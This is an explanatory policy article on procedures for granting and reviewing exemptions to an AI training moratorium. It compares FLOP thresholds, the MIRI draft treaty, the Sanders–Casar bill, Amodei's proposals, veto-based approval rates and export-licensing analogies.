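# Procedures for granting and reviewing exemptions to an AI training moratorium

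## What an exemption to a training moratorium is

An AI training moratorium is a binding halt on training AI systems above a stated limit, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. An exemption is permission to do something the moratorium would otherwise forbid, such as training one particular medical model, or any model of a certain kind. The limit still applies to everyone else. An exemption therefore differs from the loosening that Finke (2026) studies in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, where the parties cap the computing power used for training and later raise the cap for everybody.

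No moratorium on AI training is in force as of December 2026, so nobody has yet applied for an exemption from one. Researchers have written several draft treaties. One is the MIRI draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has rules in place. The bill was unlikely to pass, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Others have called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did so in an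 essay of 30 November 2026 but rejected a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network that turns an input into an output. Training sets the values of these numbers. The developer breaks text, images or measurements into small units called tokens and has the network predict them. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the next predictions. One such process from start to finish is called a training run. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a huge general dataset, then move to post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Using the finished model, called inference, is separate from training and takes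 far less hardware.

These adjustments are all arithmetic, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic steps in it, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total is different from the speed of the machine, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A thousand chips working for a week do about the same amount of training as ten chips working for two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the total as a proxy for what the finished model may be able to do, and the speed as an indication of how large a run a given cluster of chips could manage.

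FLOP is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it exists. A developer can calculate the FLOP in advance from the size of the model and dataset, and an inspector can check the answer against the number of chips and the days they ran. More compute has also generally meant more capable models, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a FLOP threshold.

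The Sanders–Casar bill bases its permanent ban on capability instead of compute. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A capability limit makes an exemption procedure harder to run. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed a FLOP limit, but may not know whether it exceeds a capability limit until the model is finished, when the training that needed permission has already happened.

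### The thresholds in the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft agreement sets two main thresholds for training. The parties must prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and obtain approval. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without reporting or approval. The draft also caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, mainly to cover models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with weights that anyone can download. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can limit how much further people develop them.

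Two bodies run the arrangement. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) coordinates monitoring, reviews the training runs that developers report, and may authorise exceptions. Each Council member can veto the CTB's decisions.

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The largest cluster that the draft would allow outside declared and monitored facilities is sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. These chips would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in two years if they ran at 8-bit precision and at half their theoretical speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

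Scher and colleagues say that numbers like these are best guesses. They set the Strict Threshold a little below the size of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better training methods. Others would set the threshold much higher. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected the thresholds from the four proposals in their review that specify one, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

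| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Approval or licence for runs above | Licence or monitoring for clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft agreement) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second |
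| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and demand for exemptions would differ too. A low threshold covers many harmless training runs, so the authority would receive many applications with a decent case. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would lead to few applications, all of them to train very large models.

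### Three ways a run can be lawful

Most training under a moratorium would be lawful because it falls below the compute threshold. For example, a university group that trains a small model with 10^21 FLOP would need no exemption from the MIRI draft agreement.

A training run above the moratorium's threshold can be lawful under either a general authorisation or an individual licence. A general authorisation is a standing permission that the authority issues in advance for a class of runs, with published terms. A developer who meets those terms can go ahead without waiting for a decision on its own case. An individual licence covers one described run by one named applicant, and the authority grants it after review. A general authorisation is usually faster but involves less scrutiny of each run.

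The MIRI draft agreement does not fit neatly into these categories. Each run between the two thresholds needs written approval, which is much like an individual licence but not strictly an exemption, because the treaty does not ban those runs. The actual exemptions come from a single paragraph of Article IV, which allows the CTB to authorise "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can let a run exceed the Strict Threshold under CTB oversight, or it can create a presumption of approval for runs between the thresholds. The agreement leaves open whether carve-outs would cover classes of runs or be decided case by case. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement refers to "certain kinds of specialized training runs", which suggests classes, but the requirement for CTB oversight suggests attention to each case.

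Permission also changes the legal status of a training run. Under Article II, the parties must assume that any AI development which exceeds the limits without explicit CTB authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual purpose. The draft lets states respond to credible evidence of such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action. A hospital network that trained an oversized diagnostic model without authorisation could therefore face these measures.

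### An invented example: the medical consortium

Suppose a public medical consortium wants to train a model for clinical use, with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The consortium and these figures are invented.

A standard rule of thumb is that the size of a training run, in arithmetic operations, is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two (one multiplication and one addition) while the network makes its prediction and about four while the program works out the correction.

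- Size of the run: 6 × (5×10^10 parameters) × (1×10^13 tokens) = 3×10^24 FLOP.
- Against the Strict Threshold: 3×10^24 ÷ 1×10^24 = 3, so the run is three times the limit.
- Theoretical speed of 4,000 H100-equivalents: 4,000 × 9.9×10^14 = 3.96×10^18 FLOP per second.
- Speed in practice: chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the cluster manages 0.4 × 3.96×10^18 ≈ 1.58×10^18 FLOP per second.
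- Duration: 3×10^24 ÷ 1.58×10^18 ≈ 1.9 million seconds, and at 86,400 seconds a day that is about 22 days.

On the 16 chips that the MIRI draft agreement would leave unmonitored, the run would take 15 years at the same precision and utilisation. The consortium therefore cannot practically do the run on unmonitored chips, and it needs an exemption under the agreement.

The developer could avoid needing an exemption by keeping the model at 50 billion parameters and cutting the data to 3.3 trillion tokens, or by keeping the data and shrinking the model to about 17 billion parameters. Either change brings the run down to 10^24 FLOP, where ordinary approval is enough. It could also post-train an existing open model of the same size on up to about 330 billion tokens, which stays within the 10^23 FLOP ceiling. A reviewer would surely want to know why none of these options would work.

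Under the other three proposals in the table, the run itself is too small to need permission. But the cluster's theoretical speed of nearly 4×10^18 FLOP per second is above the licensing limits in both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, so the consortium, or whoever rents it the chips, would still have to deal with a regulator.

A run of 3×10^24 FLOP is not at the frontier by the standards of late 2026, but it is the size that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The same chips could produce a general chatbot in the same 22 days, and an outsider counting FLOP could not tell that run from the medical one.

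### Why states would want exceptions, and what they cost

The most obvious reason for exemptions is that a ban sacrifices some benefits, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, so a FLOP limit will stop some large runs that pose no threat, and an exemption procedure can correct these mistakes case by case. Even Barnett (2026), a firm advocate of restraint who wants governments to keep the power to stop frontier training, holds in *The Closing Window* that some runs should go ahead if they are small or aim at narrow, safe domains. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, so this view is more a sign of what the drafters intended than independent support for exemptions.

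Safety research is another reason to allow exemptions. A moratorium is meant to give people time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, but some of that research may require training models.

Exemptions can also help keep states inside the agreement. Finke argues that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much. Finke is writing about exit from the agreement, but the same reasoning applies to exemptions: a government that can get its medical or military project approved has less reason to hide it or to leave. This matters at the consortium's scale because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but may miss smaller ones. A secret cluster of 4,000 would be much harder to detect, whereas a licence applicant tells the authority where its chips are.

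Every exemption, however, produces a model that outlasts the permission. Barnett points out that states could find it infeasible to prove to one another that every copy of a trained model is gone, even when it is, because weights are only files. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the model takes only a few. The consortium's weights would fill about 100 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits in the memory of two H100s. An authority can therefore revoke a licence during the run or order deletion afterwards, but it cannot be sure that no copies remain.

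Exemptions also make the ban harder to police. If all large training is illegal, any that inspectors find is a violation. If some is legal, inspectors have to establish that the chips are running the approved job and not another one, which is technically harder, and rival governments have to believe them. Interested parties will also shape their projects to fit the exemptions, for example by adding a medical use if medicine is a permitted purpose. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition that would loosen an agreement, regardless of the condition's intent, and they would probably treat the conditions for an exemption the same way.

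The danger added by an exemption depends on the model. For the consortium's run it seems modest at first, since comparable models from 2025 are already on the internet and Barnett considers today's systems not catastrophically dangerous. But this assumes that training methods stay roughly the same. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after two years the same 3×10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took nine times as much, or 2.7×10^25 FLOP, which is well past the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed for everyone. The MIRI draft agreement is meant to limit these gains by restricting research into better algorithms and allowing only whitelisted techniques in runs above the Monitored Threshold. If either measure is imperfectly enforced, an exemption that specifies only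 a number of FLOP will permit more capable models every year without any decision to loosen it.

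## Who decides

Even if everyone agrees that the medical consortium's run deserves an exemption, the choice of who grants it affects how long the consortium waits, who sees its training code and whether rival governments trust the decision. There are four main options.

| Who decides | What other states can do | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The state certifies its own runs | Protest, if they find out | The run goes ahead |
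| A national regulator licenses runs and notifies others | Protest, with notice | The run waits for a licence |
| A national licence takes effect unless others object | Block the run before a deadline | The licensed run goes ahead |
| An international body decides | Vote, or use a veto if they have one | The run waits |

The entries in the last column will decide more cases than one might expect, because some requests will get very little attention. Regulators are short of staff, and objecting to another country's project takes diplomatic effort.

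### The state certifies its own runs

A government that certifies its own training runs doesn't need outside permission or have to show its code to foreigners. This is the fastest arrangement and probably the only one most governments would accept for defence runs. It also suits leaders who dislike outside control. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

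A government that certifies its own training runs has an interest in the outcome. In the same speech, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to classify its own largest run as safety research. Other governments know this, so they will discount even an honest certificate and may start issuing convenient ones themselves. In whaling, for example, governments can issue their own permits for scientific catches, and Japan killed thousands of whales under such permits while commercial whaling was banned. Foreign inspections would make a state's certificates easier to believe, but they would also remove much of the secrecy that makes self-certification attractive.

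A pact among laboratories would move the same conflict of interest from governments to companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and for industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If competitors decided on one another's exemptions, they could trade approvals or join together against whoever was ahead.

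The companies' earlier promises also offer little reassurance. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each undertaken to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. This accusation comes from politicians promoting a bill. OpenAI has since disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, so a laboratory can stop voluntarily. But OpenAI's leaders, who also proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes, named no government role and no means of enforcement, and a company that pauses on those terms also decides for itself when to resume.

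### A national regulator licenses runs and notifies others

Unlike a pact among companies, a regulator can demand documents, enter buildings and take offenders to court. It can also be separate from the ministry or company that wants the training run. A country can set one up without waiting for a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the same group's ambitious plan for 2040 starts with international coordination.

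Notification lets other governments compare the location and size of an approved run with their own satellite imagery and intelligence, but they still cannot stop it. The regulator answers to its own country's politicians, who will ask why it refused a project that a rival country has just licensed. This pressure could easily lower standards even if every regulator is honest.

Countries may also create incompatible regimes. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, a task force under Jay Clayton is examining possible regulation, as IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026) reported in October. Two more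 detailed American proposals show who might decide at the national level.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would give the main decisions to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the department's rules, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reported. A board of experts would advise the department.

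This is closer to a licensing system that follows a pause than to a set of exemptions from one. Approval also comes late for a training moratorium, because by the time a company seeks permission to deploy a model, the model exists and somebody could copy or steal its weights. It therefore matters most whether the department could refuse the plan submitted at the start. The word "final" suggests an earlier approval, but a company could be required to file a plan without having to wait for an answer.

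Under the separate permanent ban, according to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined in the bill as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of these traits is the capacity to deceive humans, so a safety researcher who trains a small deceptive model to test detection methods would want to know whom to ask for permission. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar lists no exemption for such work, though a summary that short would leave out a lot. According to the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and somebody would have to hold the system lawfully while that happens. This could become a narrow route for government-supervised safety work.

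Much would depend on how the department interpreted the six traits. Reason objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. They include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Facing these penalties, a cautious laboratory would ask for a ruling on almost anything, and the officials who issued the rulings would in practice be granting exemptions. The department would be a cabinet-level agency, so its head would presumably be a political appointee whom the president could dismiss. A new president could change the exemption policy without changing the law.

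Other critics doubt that the United States should pause alone, or in the way the bill proposes. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. The bill would direct the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Judging by the sponsors' descriptions, the American pause would not depend on reaching one.

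### Amodei's November 2026 principles

Amodei rejects a moratorium, but the legislation he outlines would require someone to decide which training runs may continue. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he had already argued in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous AI.

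The November version would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. A qualified agency would also stop models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train. That seems fair, except that a run under Amodei's plan is generally legal until someone blocks it, whereas a run under a moratorium is illegal until someone permits it. An overworked agency would therefore delay safe projects under a moratorium but let dangerous ones continue under Amodei's plan.

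Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that officials do not block training runs arbitrarily or in secret. An exemption procedure would need the same protection. He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. The consortium might then need permission from both the federal government and the state where its data centre is located. That gives local voters some protection if the federal agency is lax, but it also lets a second government refuse permission.

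*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf's complaint about the September essay also applies to the November one. The head of a leading AI company is proposing the rules for which AI companies may train. This does not make the proposal wrong, and a power to block training would bind Anthropic too. But capability thresholds with matching safeguards favour companies that already have large safety teams, and the consortium is not one of them.

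### A national licence that others can block

Under a no-objection procedure, a national authority issues the licence and other governments have a fixed time to block it. The best-known model comes from the UN Security Council's sanctions committees, which handle requests for exceptions to asset freezes, travel bans and trade restrictions.

Each committee has fifteen members, one for each state on the Security Council, and acts by consensus. For most routine business, the chair circulates a proposed decision in writing instead of holding a meeting, and sets a deadline, usually five or ten working days. If no member objects by then, the committee adopts the proposal. A single objection blocks it.

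A member that needs more time can place a hold, which keeps the request pending without rejecting it. Holds can do as much damage as objections. By 2002, the committee for Iraq had more than $5 billion of contracts on hold under the oil-for-food programme, mostly at the request of the United States. The Security Council then changed the rules so that contracts went to the committee only if they included goods on a published list of items with possible military uses. The committee for sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida now limits pending matters to six months, but can extend this in extraordinary circumstances.

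The UN's rules for frozen bank accounts make a distinction that would be useful for AI, between exemptions that go ahead unless a committee rejects them and exemptions that need its approval. Under Security Council resolution 1452 of 2002, a state that wants to release money for someone's food, rent or medicine notifies the sanctions committee and may go ahead unless the committee decides against it within three working days (originally 48 hours). For extraordinary expenses, the committee has to approve the release. Because the committee acts by consensus, a single member can block a payment for extraordinary expenses but not one for basic needs.

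If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a close relative of the MIRI draft agreement, treats silence as approval for ordinary monitored runs. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may proceed if the international agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period by sending a notice, as often as it likes, and the state concerned can appeal against excessive delay. Only the expert agency's silence matters, because other governments have no individual right to object.

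For the consortium, a sanctions-style hold could be worse than a refusal. Its training run takes 22 days, and a six-month hold would last about eight times as long. The 4,000 chips it needs are worth around $125 million at 2025 prices. Their owner could use them for other work during the hold, but few hospitals could keep a booking for that much hardware open for six months.

Approval by silence can also let through a run that the authority should have stopped. To judge a training run, a government needs people who can read the code and inspect the data, and many governments have hardly any. If nobody reviews the application within ten working days, the licence takes effect anyway. An AI authority that wrongly approves a run may then have to deal with copies of the model for years, whereas a sanctions committee that wrongly releases a month's rent loses only that money. Approval by silence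 therefore seems reasonable for medium-sized runs using familiar methods but hard to defend for runs above the ban's threshold.

### An international body decides

An international body can apply one standard to all applicants. It can also notice what national regulators miss, such as three modest projects in different countries that are parts of one large project. Rival governments are more likely to trust its decisions, particularly if their own experts took part. But applicants have to show their code to foreign officials, and a deadlock in the body can stop harmless work everywhere.

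The two related drafts differ sharply on who has the final say. If Anyone Builds It gives each of fifteen Council members one vote. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected states, and nobody has a veto. Exemptions need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the ten elected members could approve an oversized run even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all opposed it. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that. The MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, gives each of those two governments a veto.

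### From application to training in the MIRI draft agreement

Suppose the consortium is in Brazil, which has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Executive Council. Under Articles III and IV, as Scher and colleagues drafted them, its oversized run would have to pass through these steps:

1. The CTB authorises a carve-out that covers the run. Article IV names medical technology as a possible subject, and leaves room for further activities that the Director-General, who heads the CTB, considers safe. It is unclear whether the Director-General must also find a medical run safe or only the activities that the article does not name.
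2. The United States and China each have the chance to veto the carve-out. One veto is enough.
3. Brazil reports the run to the CTB before it starts, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff get supervised access to the data, and the CTB may refuse the run if that access is insufficient.
4. An American and a Chinese inspector go to the data centre. They check that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist, and both must approve in writing before training may start. Either can refuse or demand changes.
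5. During training, the CTB can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

Only three countries can stop the run alone, and between them they have five chances to do so before training begins. The United States and China can each veto the carve-out or withhold their own inspector's signature, and Brazil can decline to report the run.

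Three situations can each add two points to the count, for a maximum of eleven. If the carve-out covers a whole class of medical models, the CTB may still have to approve this particular run, and either Council member could veto that approval. If the consortium uses a technique that is not on the whitelist, either member could veto the change to the whitelist. If training is paused, either could veto the CTB's decision to let it resume.

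A carve-out can give runs below the Strict Threshold a presumption of approval, but that presumption covers only the CTB's own decision. The inspectors must also sign, and Article IV neither sets them a deadline nor requires them to explain a refusal. An applicant with a presumption in its favour could still wait indefinitely for one inspector's signature.

The Director-General is not fully independent of the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus and appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, so anyone hoping for a second term needs both governments to agree. Neither government can dismiss a Director-General alone, because a recall also requires consensus.

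A more serious problem is that Article III lets each Council member veto CTB decisions, apparently without exception. On a plain reading, that includes pause orders, so the United States could veto an order to pause an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The veto is meant to stop either country from getting a dangerous run approved over the other's objection, but here it would help a country keep a dangerous run going. The drafters could fix this by limiting the veto to permissions.

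### The objection that two states hold all the power

A hospital in Brazil could satisfy every expert at the CTB and still lose its training run over a tariff dispute. It would also have to open its training code to inspectors from the two countries with the largest AI industries. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember what they read. The CTB shares information about declared runs only with the United States and China.

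Scher and colleagues reply that these two countries are the leading powers in AI and that no agreement can work without both. A small Council can also change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They leave the question of who else should have a seat to negotiation, since other powerful states will join only if it serves their interests. The Council can expand, and it can invite other countries to join its discussions without a vote.

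This is a good argument for giving the United States and China a veto over very large runs, since neither will stop its own companies if the other can approve exceptions alone. The argument is much weaker when applied to every run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues themselves write that models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. Yet a university in São Paulo using twice that much compute would need both an American and a Chinese inspector present. Inspectors would be travelling constantly, and either government could block the run to punish Brazil by not sending one.

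### How many runs would get through

Giving more countries a veto would answer the complaint about unequal power, but each added veto lowers the chance of approval. Suppose each member approves a typical request with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A Council of two would then approve 81% of requests (0.9^2), and a Council of five would approve about 59% (0.9^5). A sanctions committee of fifteen, where any member can object, would approve about 21%.

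Under the MIRI draft agreement, the two states each get at least two opportunities to refuse an oversized run. If each decision independently had a 90% chance of approval, 66% of runs (0.9^4) would pass. But a state that has accepted a carve-out will usually approve the runs it covers, so the figure should be closer to 81% (0.9^2).

Independence is a strong assumption. Governments read the same technical file and listen to their allies, which makes their answers more alike and raises the pass rate. If all the members always agreed, the pass rate would be 90% regardless of how many there were. Rivalry could lower or raise it, because two governments might block each other's projects in revenge or quietly agree to approve them all.

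Some requests deserve refusal, so a high pass rate is not the aim. It is more useful to compare a request that most members support with one that divides them. The table uses the same assumption of independence.

| Decision rule | Each member approves with probability 0.9 | Each member approves with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, each with a veto | 81% pass | 25% pass |
| Five members, each with a veto | 59% pass | 3% pass |
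| Fifteen members, two-thirds majority | 99.8% pass | 15% pass |

On these figures, the two-thirds vote is better than the two-member veto at both tasks, approving nearly every popular request and fewer of the controversial ones. But a training run that the United States or China fears could still go ahead, and either country could wreck the agreement by leaving. The majority might also be wrong, or know less about AI than the two countries it outvoted.

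A mixed design is probably better. Runs above the Strict Threshold could need the consent of both the United States and China, with a deadline for their answers. Runs below it could go to the technical agency under the 30-day rule, with a limit on extensions. The consortium would then have a reason to cut its training data to bring the run down to 10^24 FLOP, because it could count on an answer by a known date without needing two rival governments to agree.

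## General authorisations or individual licences

A deadline helps the medical consortium only if the authority has enough reviewers to meet it. An authority can keep most projects out of the queue by publishing a general authorisation for some classes of training run and reserving individual licences for the rest. Governments have used both routes in export control for decades. They restrict foreign sales of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses, such as advanced chips), but permit most of the sales that exporters ask about.

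### How exporters get permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses American dual-use exports. Its general authorisations, called licence exceptions, let an exporter ship without applying if it judges that the goods, the buyer and the destination meet the published conditions. If the exporter misreads the conditions and makes a shipment that doesn't meet them, the export is illegal. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers many controlled goods bound for close allies, and another covers replacement parts.

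These exceptions have supplemented individual licences more than replaced them, at least for military equipment. BIS counted $53.6 billion of exports in the "600 series", a category of less sensitive military items, between October 2013 and June 2023. Individual licences covered 49.5% of that value, Strategic Trade Authorization 12.8% and the replacement-parts exception 9.9%.

Britain's open general export licences work in much the same way, except that exporters register to use them. A standard individual licence covers up to a stated quantity of specified goods for a specified recipient. An intermediate type, the open individual licence, lets one named exporter make many shipments of specified goods to specified destinations. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports 10,416 standard individual licences, 247 open individual licences and 1,590 registrations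 for open general licences for 2025. A single registration can cover any number of shipments, so these counts do not show which route carries more trade.

The United States can also approve the buyer instead of the sale. Under its validated end-user scheme, officials vet a foreign facility once, and exporters may then send it listed goods without individual licences. The regulations in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* allow 30 days to decide a request. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a committee of agencies decides, and a member that disagrees can appeal as it would over a disputed licence. In September 2025 BIS revoked the authorisations in China, which had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there import American manufacturing equipment without licences. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* calls the old arrangement a loophole.

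An AI authority could copy any of these by authorising a class of training runs, one developer's series of similar runs, or a data centre. Approving a facility works for goods because much of the danger depends on who receives them. A developer can still train a dangerous model in a data centre with excellent security, so approving the data centre would settle only the questions of theft and inspectors' access.

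### The American review clock

Executive Order 12981, in the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), sets the timetable for individual licences. BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The limit is exactly long enough for a dispute to go all the way to the top:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides the case or refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
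| Defense, Energy and State recommend approval or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department doesn't respond within 30 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the department's first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the other two.

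Few disputes get that far. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee, and that 5% to 10% of its decisions went to the next level. With 38,000 applications a year, that would be about 380 disputes for a civil servant to settle and 19 to 38 for political appointees. Kim was defending the system against a proposed amendment, but the numbers are plausible given how much trouble an appeal takes. The inspectors in the MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, can refuse a run without giving a reason or getting a senior official to sign.

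The clock has two weaknesses. It stops while the applicant answers questions and while officials check the buyer, consult other governments or seek assurances from them. And although another department's failure to respond counts as consent, the exporter still has no licence if BIS misses the 90-day limit, and the order creates no right that the exporter could enforce in court.

### Caseloads, delays and refusals

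BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174.

The average application took 38 days in fiscal 2023. BIS reports averages of 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when it processed only about 30,500 applications. It points out that this is still well within 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. A July 2026 letter to the bureau, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the legal limit.

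Exporters describe much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 of them in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The sample is small, two-thirds of it comes from the semiconductor industry, and firms with complaints were probably more likely to answer. But the survey and the official average could both be right, because BIS averages only the applications it has processed. An application that has been pending for a year doesn't affect the average until it is decided. Several respondents said that applications for China were waiting at the final stage for policy guidance from BIS's leaders.

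British applicants get faster answers, though not as fast as the government intends. The Export Control Joint Unit aims to finish 70% of standard individual applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. On its newer computer system, it finished 53% and 91% within those times in 2025, and 66% and 92% in the first quarter of 2026.

British officials refused only 501 standard individual licences in 2025, or 5% of decisions. In the United States, BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, but its latest annual report gives no overall refusal rate. The other 15% included applications that BIS returned without action, which it can do when, for example, the exporter has not supplied enough information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the approval rate changes depending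 on whether these cases are counted. Shepardson reported for Reuters that in fiscal 2022 the government approved 69.9% of applications involving China, denied or returned the rest, and took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all countries.

A 95% approval rate would be only partial evidence that officials spend most of their time on harmless exports that a general authorisation could have released. The rate leaves out exporters who withdraw their applications or never apply because they expect a refusal. According to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*, British officials processed 15,464 standard individual applications that year but issued, refused or revoked only 11,415 licences. Reviewers also attach conditions to licences, which American officials told GAO are critical to reducing security risks.

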